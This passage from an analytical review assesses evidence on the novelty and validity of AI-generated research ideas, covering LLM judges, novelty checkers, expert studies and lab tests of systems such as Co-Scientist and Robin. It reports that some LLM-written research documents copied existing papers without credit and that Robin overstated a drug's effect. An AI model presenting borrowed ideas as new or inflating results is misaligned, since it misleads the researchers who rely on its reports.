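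An LLM judge can read the two texts and compare what they propose, but it can still miss an earlier paper that the search didn't find, and it may not give novelty enough weight. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that LLM reviewers focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do. Researchers nevertheless use novelty ratings to compare systems. For example, *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher ratings for novelty, impact and testability for its own system's hypotheses than for those of two other systems.

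### LLM judges and experts on RQ-Bench

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tests whether LLM judges can assess novelty by having them score research questions, which are easier to compare than full proposals. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 computer science papers that appeared between January 2025 and April 2026. For each paper, language models identified the earlier papers that most influenced it, the gaps its authors saw in that earlier work, and the questions it answered. People checked 50 of these questions and agreed that the source paper addressed every one.

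Six models then read the earlier papers and each wrote five questions of its own. Two of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also served as judges. They scored every question from 0 to 3 on three qualities:

- **Originality:** the earlier papers don't already contain the question.
- **Gap:** the question addresses something that those papers leave open.
- **Non-obviousness:** the question is more than the next step that any reader would suggest.

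The judges first scored each question separately, then scored the published question and a model's five questions side by side. A model won on a quality if the best of its five questions scored higher than the published one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with these win rates.

| Quality | Gemini, separately | Gemini, side by side | DeepSeek, separately | DeepSeek, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
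| Originality | 56.1% | 74.0% | 56.7% | 51.4% |
| Gap | 64.8% | 88.9% | 74.5% | 71.1% |
| Non-obviousness | 44.5% | 79.3% | 43.3% | 53.3% |

Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that seeing the questions side by side strengthens the judges' preference for the model. That is clearly true of Gemini, but two of DeepSeek's three figures fell.

The win rates are also poor evidence of a preference, because they compare the best of the model's five questions with a single one. If all six questions were equally good and there were no ties, one of the model's five would score highest five times in six, or 83% of the time. Ties lower this figure. If every question, whoever wrote it, were equally likely to score 1 or 2, the model would win 48% of the time, tie 50% and lose less than 2%. DeepSeek's side-by-side figures for non-obviousness were 53% wins, 39% ties and 8% losses, so its 53% could arise without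 any preference for GPT-5.5's questions.

Two human experts judged whether the published question or one of GPT-5.5's was less obvious in each of 50 cases, without knowing which was which. The table shows their choices and those of the LLM judges for the same cases.

| Judge | Chose GPT-5.5's question | Chose the published question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
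| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

Each expert saw only one of the model's questions, so if there were no real difference between the model's questions and the published ones, each side should win about half the time. Expert 1's preference for the published questions is far too strong to be chance. Expert 2's could be chance, because a split at least as uneven as 28 to 19 would occur by chance about one time in four.

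The best-of-five design still slightly affects the experts' comparison. The question they saw was the "best" of the five, but Sinhahajari and colleagues don't explain who or what chose it. If an LLM judge chose it, the experts might have preferred one of the other four. The design could therefore explain part of the gap between experts and LLM judges, though probably not a split as lopsided as Expert 1's.

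On individual cases, the experts agreed with the LLM judges not much more often than expected by chance. Expert 1 and Gemini agreed in 22% of cases, while random choices with the same totals would agree in about 19%. The other expert-LLM pairs agreed in 28% to 40% of cases, at most about four points above chance. The two experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, compared with 49% expected by chance.

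The experts complained that many of the generated questions were narrow. In one case, the earlier paper described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. GPT-5.5's question was how to adapt the program to one special rule of shogi. The published question was how to use AlphaZero's method of searching ahead to train language models to reason. Both experts chose the published question, but both LLM judges chose GPT-5.5's.

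Embeddings did not show this narrowness, since the published questions were closer to the earlier papers than the generated ones were. It did appear when the LLM judges scored how far each question depended on a particular earlier paper, from 0 for a broad question to 3 for one tied to that paper. This comparison used the broadest of the model's five questions, which favoured the model. Even so, Gemini rated GPT-5.5's question narrower than the published one in 61% of cases and broader in 7%, while DeepSeek rated it narrower in 48% and broader in 15%. This makes narrowness a better-supported finding than the judges' preference for generated questions.

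The models' questions were narrow partly because the original prompt asked for specific questions and told the models not to introduce themes from outside the papers. When the researchers removed these instructions, Gemini's questions became about as broad as the published ones, at least when Gemini scored them separately. The average originality score it gave its own questions fell from 2.39 to 1.90, so it may have been scoring narrow detail as originality. In a new set of 50 cases, the experts still preferred the published questions, by 31 to 12 and 28 to 18.

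Sinhahajari and colleagues also argue that narrowness explains the experts' verdicts, because the question an expert found less obvious was often the one the LLM judges rated as broader. For Expert 1, the two judgments matched in 72% to 76% of cases. But the published questions won most comparisons on both obviousness and breadth, which alone would produce matches in about 65% to 71% of cases. For Expert 2, the judgments matched in 46% to 50% of cases, slightly below the expected level. Narrowness may be part of the explanation, but these figures don't establish it.

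The published questions also set a high standard, because they came from papers in the most-cited tenth of their subfields. Most researchers would find them hard to beat too. The LLM judges were told to compare questions only with the earlier papers they were given, so the originality scores measured only how much a question differed from those papers. A question that somebody had already answered elsewhere could get full marks.

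### Catching copies without rejecting new ideas

Liu and colleagues built proposals whose novelty they could largely control, so they didn't have to ask anyone for an opinion. They started with 100 papers from a 2026 machine learning conference and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 disguise each as a new proposal in four ways, from changing the tense to giving it a different motivation and structure. They dropped papers without enough related work, which left 380 disguised copies. The check compared each copy with up to 20 papers. It should reject the copy in the version of the test where these included the original paper, and accept it in the version where they didn't.

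To get examples of new ideas, the researchers had Sonnet write 3,000 proposals based on 30 papers from 2025. They used 400 of these. For each one, another Claude model had judged that none of the proposed contributions were in the earlier literature and that at least one was in papers that appeared after March 2026. A good check should accept these proposals, because researchers later did at least part of the work in each.

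The table shows how often seven existing checks and a new one, ClaimNov, rejected each kind of proposal. All used Sonnet 4.6 as the judge except AutoResearchClaw's, which only compares words. One of the checks comes from the idea generator that Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) built for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*

| Check | Copies rejected, original present | Copies rejected, original absent | New ideas rejected |
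|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 100% | 94% | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 100% | 24% | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 95% | 31% | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22% | 0% | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

The filter in the first row caught every copy, but it also rejected nearly everything else. It compares each proposal with five papers in turn and rejects the proposal if any paper seems to have the same problem and approach. Even if each comparison wrongly found a match only 20% of the time, five independent comparisons would reject 67% of new ideas. ScholarEval's zeros are partly a result of the threshold the researchers chose, since it has none of its own. With the best threshold, it caught 359 of the 380 copies but rejected 29.5% of the new ideas.

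ClaimNov breaks a proposal into two or three claims on average, each about a problem, a method, a resource or a result. It finds similar claims in earlier papers, and a language model rates how fully each one covers the new claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (completely). The program converts a rating r to e = (r − 1)/4, sorts the values from highest to lowest and combines them:

coverage = (e₁ + ½e₂ + ¼e₃ + …) / (1 + ½ + ¼ + …)

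The claim's novelty is 1 minus its coverage. If three earlier claims have ratings of 4, 3 and 3, the coverage is (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.125)/1.75 = 0.64 and the novelty is 0.36. The proposal's novelty is a weighted average of the novelty of its claims, but a stronger model makes the final decision after it is given all the claims and their matches.

The average novelty isn't enough to detect every disguised copy. In one copy, three of the four claims scored 0.38 or 0.39 because the original paper covered each of them at level 4. The fourth scored 0.75 because the search had found only one loosely related claim, which raised the proposal's novelty to 0.52. But the list of claims given to the judge showed that a single paper covered the other three, and the judge rejected the copy. The judge rejected 1.5% of the new ideas when given the list of claims, and 11.8% when given the most similar abstracts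 instead.

ClaimNov did slightly better than CoI-Agent on these proposals, but the difference could be chance. Its advantage was clearer on 100 new ideas to which Sonnet had added one contribution from an existing paper. ClaimNov accepted 91 of them and CoI-Agent accepted 76. The researchers also used 160 conference submissions. According to a language model that read the reviews, a reviewer of each submission had said that an earlier paper already contained one of its contributions. ClaimNov ranked that earlier paper first for only 21% of the submissions, while choosing the paper with the most similar embedding identified it for 37%.

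Human checks raise a more serious doubt about ClaimNov. People compared 45 of the supposedly new ideas with 20 earlier abstracts each and confirmed only 28 as new. ClaimNov had rejected none of the other 17. In a second group, people judged that 9 of 15 generated ideas already existed, and a version of ClaimNov had rejected only one of those 9. The samples are small and only one person judged each idea, but the results suggest that ClaimNov is good at recognising rewritten papers and poor at recognising ideas that a model has reinvented. A rewritten paper keeps all of the original's contributions, while a reinvented idea may share the central one and differ in the details.

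The test also made the search easy by supplying a short list of papers. When the researchers expanded the lists from 20 papers to about 200, ClaimNov caught 28 of 40 copies with the heaviest disguise, down from 35. A real search has to cover millions of papers and still can't reach unpublished work.

### Experts' ratings of a model's ideas

Experts can draw on knowledge that an automatic search might miss. In 2024, Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, and paid each to write one idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated an idea on the same topic as each of theirs. A third group consisted of the best of Claude's ideas, chosen by hand by a member of Si's team. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style to hide their origin, and 79 experts wrote 298 reviews with scores from 1 to 10.

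| Average score | Human ideas | Claude's ideas | Claude's ideas, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The difference in novelty was statistically significant whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point, but the small difference in feasibility was not.

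The human participants probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of an idea on the spot, and on average participants ranked theirs in the top 43% of their past ideas. Claude wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and an automatic ranking picked the top ones. This again compares the best of many attempts with a single attempt, although the selection may not have helped much. The ranking method matched the experts' scores on which ideas were good or bad 53.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

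The experts didn't agree much with one another either. When the researchers split each idea's reviewers into two groups and used one group's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other group agreed 56.1% of the time. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for reviews of finished papers at a major conference. One reviewer's score for one idea therefore means little, but the averages for different sets of ideas, each based on about a hundred reviews, can still differ reliably.

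### Copying that reviewers can miss

A reviewer may give a copied idea a high score for novelty if they don't know the paper it came from. The experts in the 2024 study looked for earlier work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to explain why an idea wasn't new. But the experts spent only about half an hour on each review and also had to score several other qualities.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 experts to look specifically for similarities between 50 LLM-written research documents and existing work. The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing paper, matching its method step by step, or borrowed significantly from one. None of the 12 acknowledged the source. Automatic plagiarism detectors did poorly in a separate test, in which the researchers had an LLM plagiarise ideas on purpose.

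With only 50 documents, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%, even if they were a random selection of such work. The experts may also have missed copies of papers they didn't know, or counted similarities that another reader would excuse, because they were asked to look for them. We would need the rate for human proposals, judged under the same instructions, to tell whether models copy more than people do. Still, the result shows that a set of ideas can get a high average rating for novelty even when a sizeable share of them aren't new.

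### Carrying out the ideas

An expert who rates an idea as exciting or likely to be effective is partly making a prediction. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested such predictions by having 43 researchers each carry out one idea from the earlier study. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea within their preferred topics and didn't know its source. They could change details such as the data but not the central method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, then wrote 181 reviews.

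| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change | Claude's ideas, before | Claude's ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for Claude's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and ended up lower. The final differences were not significant when each idea counted once. Three of the four were significant when each review counted separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. The study is therefore good evidence that Claude's initial advantage disappeared, but only weak evidence that its ideas were worse than the human ones.

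Poorer work on Claude's ideas is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers who carried them out spent less time (94 hours compared with 113), but reviewers gave both groups nearly the same scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

The reviews suggest a simpler reason. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work, and one wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Afterwards, reviewers could see the results and problems such as missing comparisons and high computing costs. Claude had also proposed some studies that were too expensive to run. In six of its 24 projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one. Leaving out these six didn't change the conclusions.

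The fall in novelty scores needs another explanation, because running an experiment can't make an idea less new. The second group of reviewers spent longer on each review (an average of 53 minutes, compared with 32 for the first group), so they may have noticed more earlier work. Novelty scores may also reflect a reviewer's general enthusiasm. In the 2024 study, they correlated with excitement scores at 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. If enthusiasm raises novelty scores, disappointing results could lower them.

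Both studies covered only ideas for new ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so the fall may be larger or smaller in other sciences or with the models of late 2026. Predicting which ideas will succeed may be difficult more generally. Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated on most measures, and for the excitement of Claude's ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Choosing the ideas that reviewers found most exciting would not have been a good way to decide which experiments to run.

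## Hypotheses from AI systems that were tested

Experts' ratings of an idea poorly predicted how it would turn out, so tested hypotheses are better evidence than highly rated ones. Most published cases come from biology, where a test usually means adding a drug or protein to cells or molecules in a laboratory. The significance of a success depends on who chose the question, how many other proposals failed and how much of the answer had already been published.

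### Co-Scientist and the leukaemia drugs

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that run on Gemini models. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language. Some agents write hypotheses, others search the literature for reasons to reject them, and one stages debates between pairs of hypotheses to decide which is better. Winners gain points and losers lose them, as in the Elo system for ranking chess players. Another agent rewrites the best hypotheses for the next round.

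Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that, across 203 research goals, these ratings kept rising the longer the system ran. Language models assign the ratings, so the rise shows only that those models rated later hypotheses higher. Human experts ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three ordinary models on 11 of the goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is the top and 4 the bottom. Random ranking would average 2.5, so with 11 goals the experts' preference could easily be chance.

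In one laboratory test, researchers asked an AI system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Experts chose which of its suggestions to test. Several drugs and combinations selectively killed leukaemia cells at concentrations relevant to treating patients. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) reports that the researchers used four lines of leukaemia cells and one line of non-cancerous cells. The compound KIRA6 worked best on one of the leukaemia lines and less well on two others.

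The tests included non-cancerous cells because many poisons kill leukaemia cells, and a useful drug has to spare healthy ones. This doesn't show whether Co-Scientist chose better drugs than an oncologist would have. To find out, the researchers would need to test drugs chosen in some other way on the same cells. Experts also picked from the system's list, so any success is due to both the system and the experts.

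### Liver fibrosis

A second test did include a human competitor. Gary Peltz's team at Stanford chose to study liver fibrosis, the scarring that builds up when the liver suffers long-term injury. They asked Co-Scientist specifically about epigenomic changes, which affect how cells use their genes without altering the DNA sequence. The system named three kinds of protein to block, and Peltz chose two more after reading the literature.

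Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, grew tiny liver-like structures from human stem cells and gave them a substance that triggers scarring and a drug that blocks one of the five targets. They measured the scarring with a fluorescent label in the cells that make collagen, the main material of scars.

| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Less scarring? |
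|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Yes |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | ZEN-3694, I-BET762, JQ1 | Yes, with all three |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | No, and it was toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | No |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | No |

Two successes out of three is a better result than none out of two, but the groups are too small to conclude much from the difference. If exactly two of the five targets work, a random split into groups of three and two would put both in the larger group 30% of the time. Each of the three failed targets was also tested with only one drug, which may have been the wrong drug for the right target.

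Peltz had reason for his choices, since drugs that block EZH2 had already reduced liver fibrosis in two kinds of mouse experiment. At least for this target, then, either the mouse results or the miniature-liver results don't hold for human patients. Guan and colleagues make a reasonable case against relying on the mouse results, because scarring may work differently in different species, but only a trial in people could settle the question.

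The system's own proposals were less new than the term "novel targets" suggests. Ning Ding and colleagues had proposed BRD4 as a target for liver fibrosis in 2015, after the BRD4 inhibitor JQ1 reduced scarring in mice. The Stanford experiment added a test in human tissue and found that vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, reduced by 91% the changes in DNA packaging that the scarring trigger causes.

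Muvija M of Reuters reported that when Google launched Co-Scientist, the company said all the approaches the system suggested for liver fibrosis showed promise. The published results were less favorable, because the DNMT1 drug did not reduce scarring and damaged the cells.

### A question whose answer was unpublished

The best-known Co-Scientist result is not a discovery by the system, because the researchers already had the answer. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) explain that validating a new hypothesis can take decades. They therefore gave the system a question that José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had taken years to answer by experiment, in work not yet published.

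The question was how cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that some bacteria carry, reach very different species of bacteria. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a shell that holds their DNA and a tail that injects it into a bacterium. The tail largely determines which species a phage can infect. cf-PICIs build their own shells but need a phage's tail to get into another cell, which should confine them to a few related species. Penadés's group worked out that the shells leave the cell without tails and then pick up tails from phages of other species.

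Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Co-Scientist returned five ranked explanations within two days, and that the top-ranked one matched the group's own. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had accessed his computer, and it had not. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) adds that the researchers were withholding their results because of a pending patent. This makes the test stricter than most tests that hide a published paper's conclusion, because the answer could not have been in the training data or found through a web search.

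They could have contained the clues, however. In the microbial ecology blog post *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, thinkmicrobe notes that the group already knew the tails came from phages, and that everything in the prompt was public. Older papers on related stretches of DNA also came fairly close. The review *Phage-mediated horizontal gene transfer and its implications for the human gut microbiome* mentions that these stretches use several phages as helpers. *Pirating conserved phage mechanisms promotes promiscuous staphylococcal pathogenicity island transfer* argues that they probably move between species all the time by exploiting machinery that different phages share. As evidence, it cites two species of *Staphylococcus* whose copies differ at only 3 of 13,847 positions.

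The islands need tails, tails determine the host, and the islands appear in many hosts, so they may use many kinds of tail. Seven other AI systems, including OpenAI's deep research tool and DeepSeek-R1, received the same information and none of them made this inference, though it looks simple in hindsight. They answered within minutes while Co-Scientist ran for days, so the comparison doesn't show whether Co-Scientist did better because of its design or its computing time.

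One question also can't establish a success rate, because a system that finds the right explanation only one time in five could still pass a single test. The most interesting part of the result may be one of the other four explanations, because nobody knew in advance whether it was correct. Penadés said his group had never thought of it and is now investigating it.

### Robin and an eye disease

Robin, a system from the San Francisco laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses the results of experiments and uses them to choose the next ones. The researchers chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe what happened next:

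1. Robin reviewed 151 papers, listed ten possible mechanisms of the disease and ranked them. It settled on helping certain cells behind the retina to clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis.
2. It reviewed about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked those too. The researchers tested the top five.
3. One of the five, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. Robin suggested measuring which genes the drug switched on, and the results pointed to *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells to get rid of fats.
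4. Robin proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

The control cells received only the solvent. This comparison can show that a drug has an effect, but unlike the liver study, this one did not also test drugs chosen by people. Ripasudil was also a fairly safe second guess, because it blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632, ROCK.

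In Robin's analysis, ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold. People who analysed the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The instrument measures the glow of thousands of cells, and the analyst has to decide which readings to exclude as debris or dead cells, so two analysts can reach different figures. But these figures differ by a factor of more than four. The drug evidently had an effect, but its size will remain unclear until someone explains the gap.

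The computational biologist Thomas Burger worries less about AI output that scientists will test in a real experiment than about AI output that becomes part of the evidence, according to *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026). Robin produces both kinds. Testing its suggested drugs on cells will reveal any that don't work, but an error in its calculation of a drug's effect goes straight into the result unless a person repeats the analysis, as someone did in this case.

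Ghareeb and colleagues say that nobody had previously proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form of the disease because of their effect on phagocytosis. But parts of the idea had already been published. Other researchers had suggested such drugs for the wet form, and Robin's search had found a paper in which the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in the same type of cell. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, had already screened for substances that stimulate phagocytosis. Some people called the idea obvious in retrospect. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the FutureHouse team thinks it would have been very hard to find without their agents, but agrees that it isn't a bold leap.

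Both views may be right, because an idea can be obvious to anyone who has read the right papers and still go unnoticed for years. Ghareeb and colleagues mention dabrafenib, a cancer drug whose action biologists understood by 2010. That action also protects hearing, but it took another ten years and a large screening experiment to discover this.

The team later added a less obvious candidate, KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' internal clock. FutureHouse (2025) knows of no earlier proposal to increase phagocytosis in this way, and reports further tests in cells taken from human tissue. The same team ran these tests, so they are not an independent replication. The preprint describes ripasudil as "validated", meaning that the drug worked on cells in a dish. *Nature* published the final papers on Robin and Co-Scientist on the same day in May 2026. According to Nature Asia, Robin's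 treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

### A robot laboratory for yeast

People carried out the experiments in the cases above, but Ross King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has connected language models and automated reasoning to a robot called Eve, which grows and measures baker's yeast. Wik (2026) explains in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the researchers gave the system the yeast's genome, information about its metabolism and the results of earlier studies. The system then chose questions, recommended experiments and revised its conclusions based on the results.

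Yeast suits these experiments because it grows quickly and, according to *Genesis* (2024), which describes a related robot laboratory, most of what is true of yeast cells is also true of human cells. *Genesis* also warns that Occam's razor is unreliable in biology, because evolution need not produce the simplest mechanism. If so, a system trained to prefer simple explanations would often be wrong about cells, and cheap experiments would be the way to correct its errors.

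It is hard to say how often the Chalmers system was right. In a university press release, Wik reports new discoveries but doesn't name any or say how many hypotheses the robot tested or how many failed. Wik refers to a paper by Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*. The press release alone supports the conclusion that the cycle runs with little human help, which is an engineering achievement, but not that its hypotheses are better than a yeast biologist's.

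### Designed proteins

Failures are easier to count when the hypotheses are narrow and similar, as they are in protein design. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body, so biologists design new proteins, called binders, to attach to a chosen target. Each design amounts to a hypothesis that the new protein will bind to its target, and a laboratory can test hundreds of them.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test of proteins that two of the company's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, designed to bind to specific targets. The company chose the targets, mostly well-studied proteins that researchers use as benchmarks. The models decided where on each target the designed proteins should attach, ran existing protein-design programs and selected the final designs. Two outside firms then made and tested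 them. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) bound their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets got at least one binder.

| Setup | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target per session | 35.1% |
| Typical campaign by specialists | 10–15% |

The last row comes from a public collection of designs against other targets, some of which may have been harder. A fairer comparison is RBX1, a protein for which one of the testing firms had already held a public competition. Mythos Preview's success rate on RBX1 was 40%, compared with 3.7% for the entrants, and its top design bound more tightly than the winning entry. But none of its 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a large protein with a smooth surface, definitely worked.

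Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because the protein clumped together and gave unclear results. The settings it describes imply about 120 designs for that target. Based on the totals Anthropic published, counting all of these designs as failures would lower the overall success rate only from 26.8% to 24.6%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes designs that its general-purpose models produced mainly through reasoning and code, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. Across five targets, about 11% of the designs bound. That is lower than Claude's rate, but the targets and tools were different, so the two figures can't be used to rank the models.

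All of this is strong evidence that AI systems can make correct predictions about proteins that nobody has made before. Novelty is also easy to check by comparing a sequence with those in databases. But each binder tests a prediction about one new case, not a general rule. Claude's 354 successes confirm that many individual predictions, but we still don't know from them why maltose-binding protein is so difficult.

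### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

One confirmed hypothesis concerns the history of the "seed" numbers used to generate elliptic curves for encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them, and the US government adopted encryption standards based on the curves in 2000. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen seeds that gave it a secret way to break the encryption. An NSA employee remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people tried to find the phrase, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for it.

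In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its internal models had worked out in under half an hour how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were generated. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock. Valsorda describes reproducing the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*.

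This is abduction, since it explains a particular fact, and the evidence for it is very strong. Each seed is 160 bits long, so even if the model had tried a trillion combinations of generator and starting time, the chance of matching a given seed by luck would be about 1 in 10³⁶. The model's contribution was to propose the true hypothesis, which earlier searchers had not considered because they were checking only phrases.

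This case is unusual because the answer reproduces the data exactly, so anyone with a computer can confirm it. Few historical questions, and hardly any biological ones, have such an answer.

### What the proofs in mathematics show

AI's most striking results of 2026 are in mathematics, where checking is easier still. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A month earlier, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, approximations even slightly better than the standard ones are computationally hard to find. Scott Aaronson's *The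 Mathocalypse* quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

Checking whether these results are true doesn't require an expert panel, and judging their novelty is almost as simple because both problems were famous and open. But the results are evidence of deductive ability, not inductive ability. A person arrived at the Riemann hypothesis by induction, and the AI added the deduction. Before that, mathematicians had checked trillions of cases by computer without finding an exception, but still didn't regard the hypothesis as established.

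There is a good argument that the proofs do bear on induction. To find a construction, a mathematician tries small cases, notices a pattern and guesses that it continues. For example, the sums of the first few odd numbers are 1, 4, 9 and 16, which suggests that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². That guess is right and has a short proof. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, which suggests that it always will, but at n = 40 it gives 41 × 41. A system that proves hard theorems presumably makes many such guesses, some right and some wrong.

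Finding these proofs must therefore have involved some induction, but the finished text doesn't show how much because it leaves out failed guesses. Mathematics also offers nearly ideal conditions for testing hypotheses. An AI system can test a mathematical guess in seconds, a single counterexample refutes it, and the examples contain no measurement error. By contrast, Penadés's group needed years to test one idea about phage tails. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI systems can produce and refine hypotheses when refutation is quick and certain, but much weaker evidence of what they can do when it is slow and uncertain.

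### Successes without the failures

A list of successes does not show how often an AI system's hypotheses succeed. Suppose that 200 laboratories each test three hypotheses from some system, that each hypothesis has a 10% chance of succeeding, and that only laboratories with at least two successes publish. Five or six laboratories would publish, and about 68% of the hypotheses in their papers would be successes, nearly seven times the true rate.

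There is no sign of selective reporting in the liver study, though selective reporting could produce a result like its two successes out of three. Peltz's team told PsyPost that the data in their paper came from a single prompt, so it is unlikely that they ran the system repeatedly and kept the best answer. That doesn't show how many other teams tried Co-Scientist on other diseases and had nothing to report.

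Candidates are also selected before any experiment, which is more sensible than testing them at random. Experts picked the leukaemia drugs, and Robin's ranking cut 30 drugs to five. The success rate therefore depends on both the system and the selection, and another laboratory with less experienced people may not get the same results.

Fixing the set of questions in advance and reporting on all of them avoids selective reporting and gives a success rate. In the First Proof challenge of February 2026, for example, mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems. Google DeepMind reports that its system Aletheia solved six of them within the week allowed.

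Biology has few comparable tests so far. The closest is *When AI Does Science* (2025), an outside audit of KOSMOS, another AI scientist. It tested three of KOSMOS's hypotheses about the effects of radiation on cells and patients against existing data, and found some of the output promising and problems with the rest. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate how often KOSMOS is right, but the auditors did not build the system, so their mixed findings are more useful evidence than another success reported by its developers.

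### More hypotheses than experiments

Testing everything would solve the problem of selection, but laboratories can't keep up. In September 2026 Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech published *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a report that combines about 15 million anonymous conversations with Gemini, a catalogue of 2,690 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 working scientists in the United States and Britain. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) summarises the survey:

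| Finding | Share of scientists |
|---|---|
| AI saves them time (6.9 hours a week on average) | About 75% |
| Their main obstacle has moved to a later stage of research in the past two years | 43.5% |
| They have more untested hypotheses waiting than three years ago | 41% |
| Physical experiments and data collection are their biggest obstacle | 24% |

The last answer was the most common, and its share rose to 30% in the physical sciences and engineering. Still, about three-quarters of the scientists surveyed named something else. The survey also records impressions, and a longer queue of hypotheses could have causes other than AI, such as tighter budgets. The claim that hypotheses are easy to produce and experiments are the bottleneck is fair for some fields, particularly those that study living things, but exaggerated for others.

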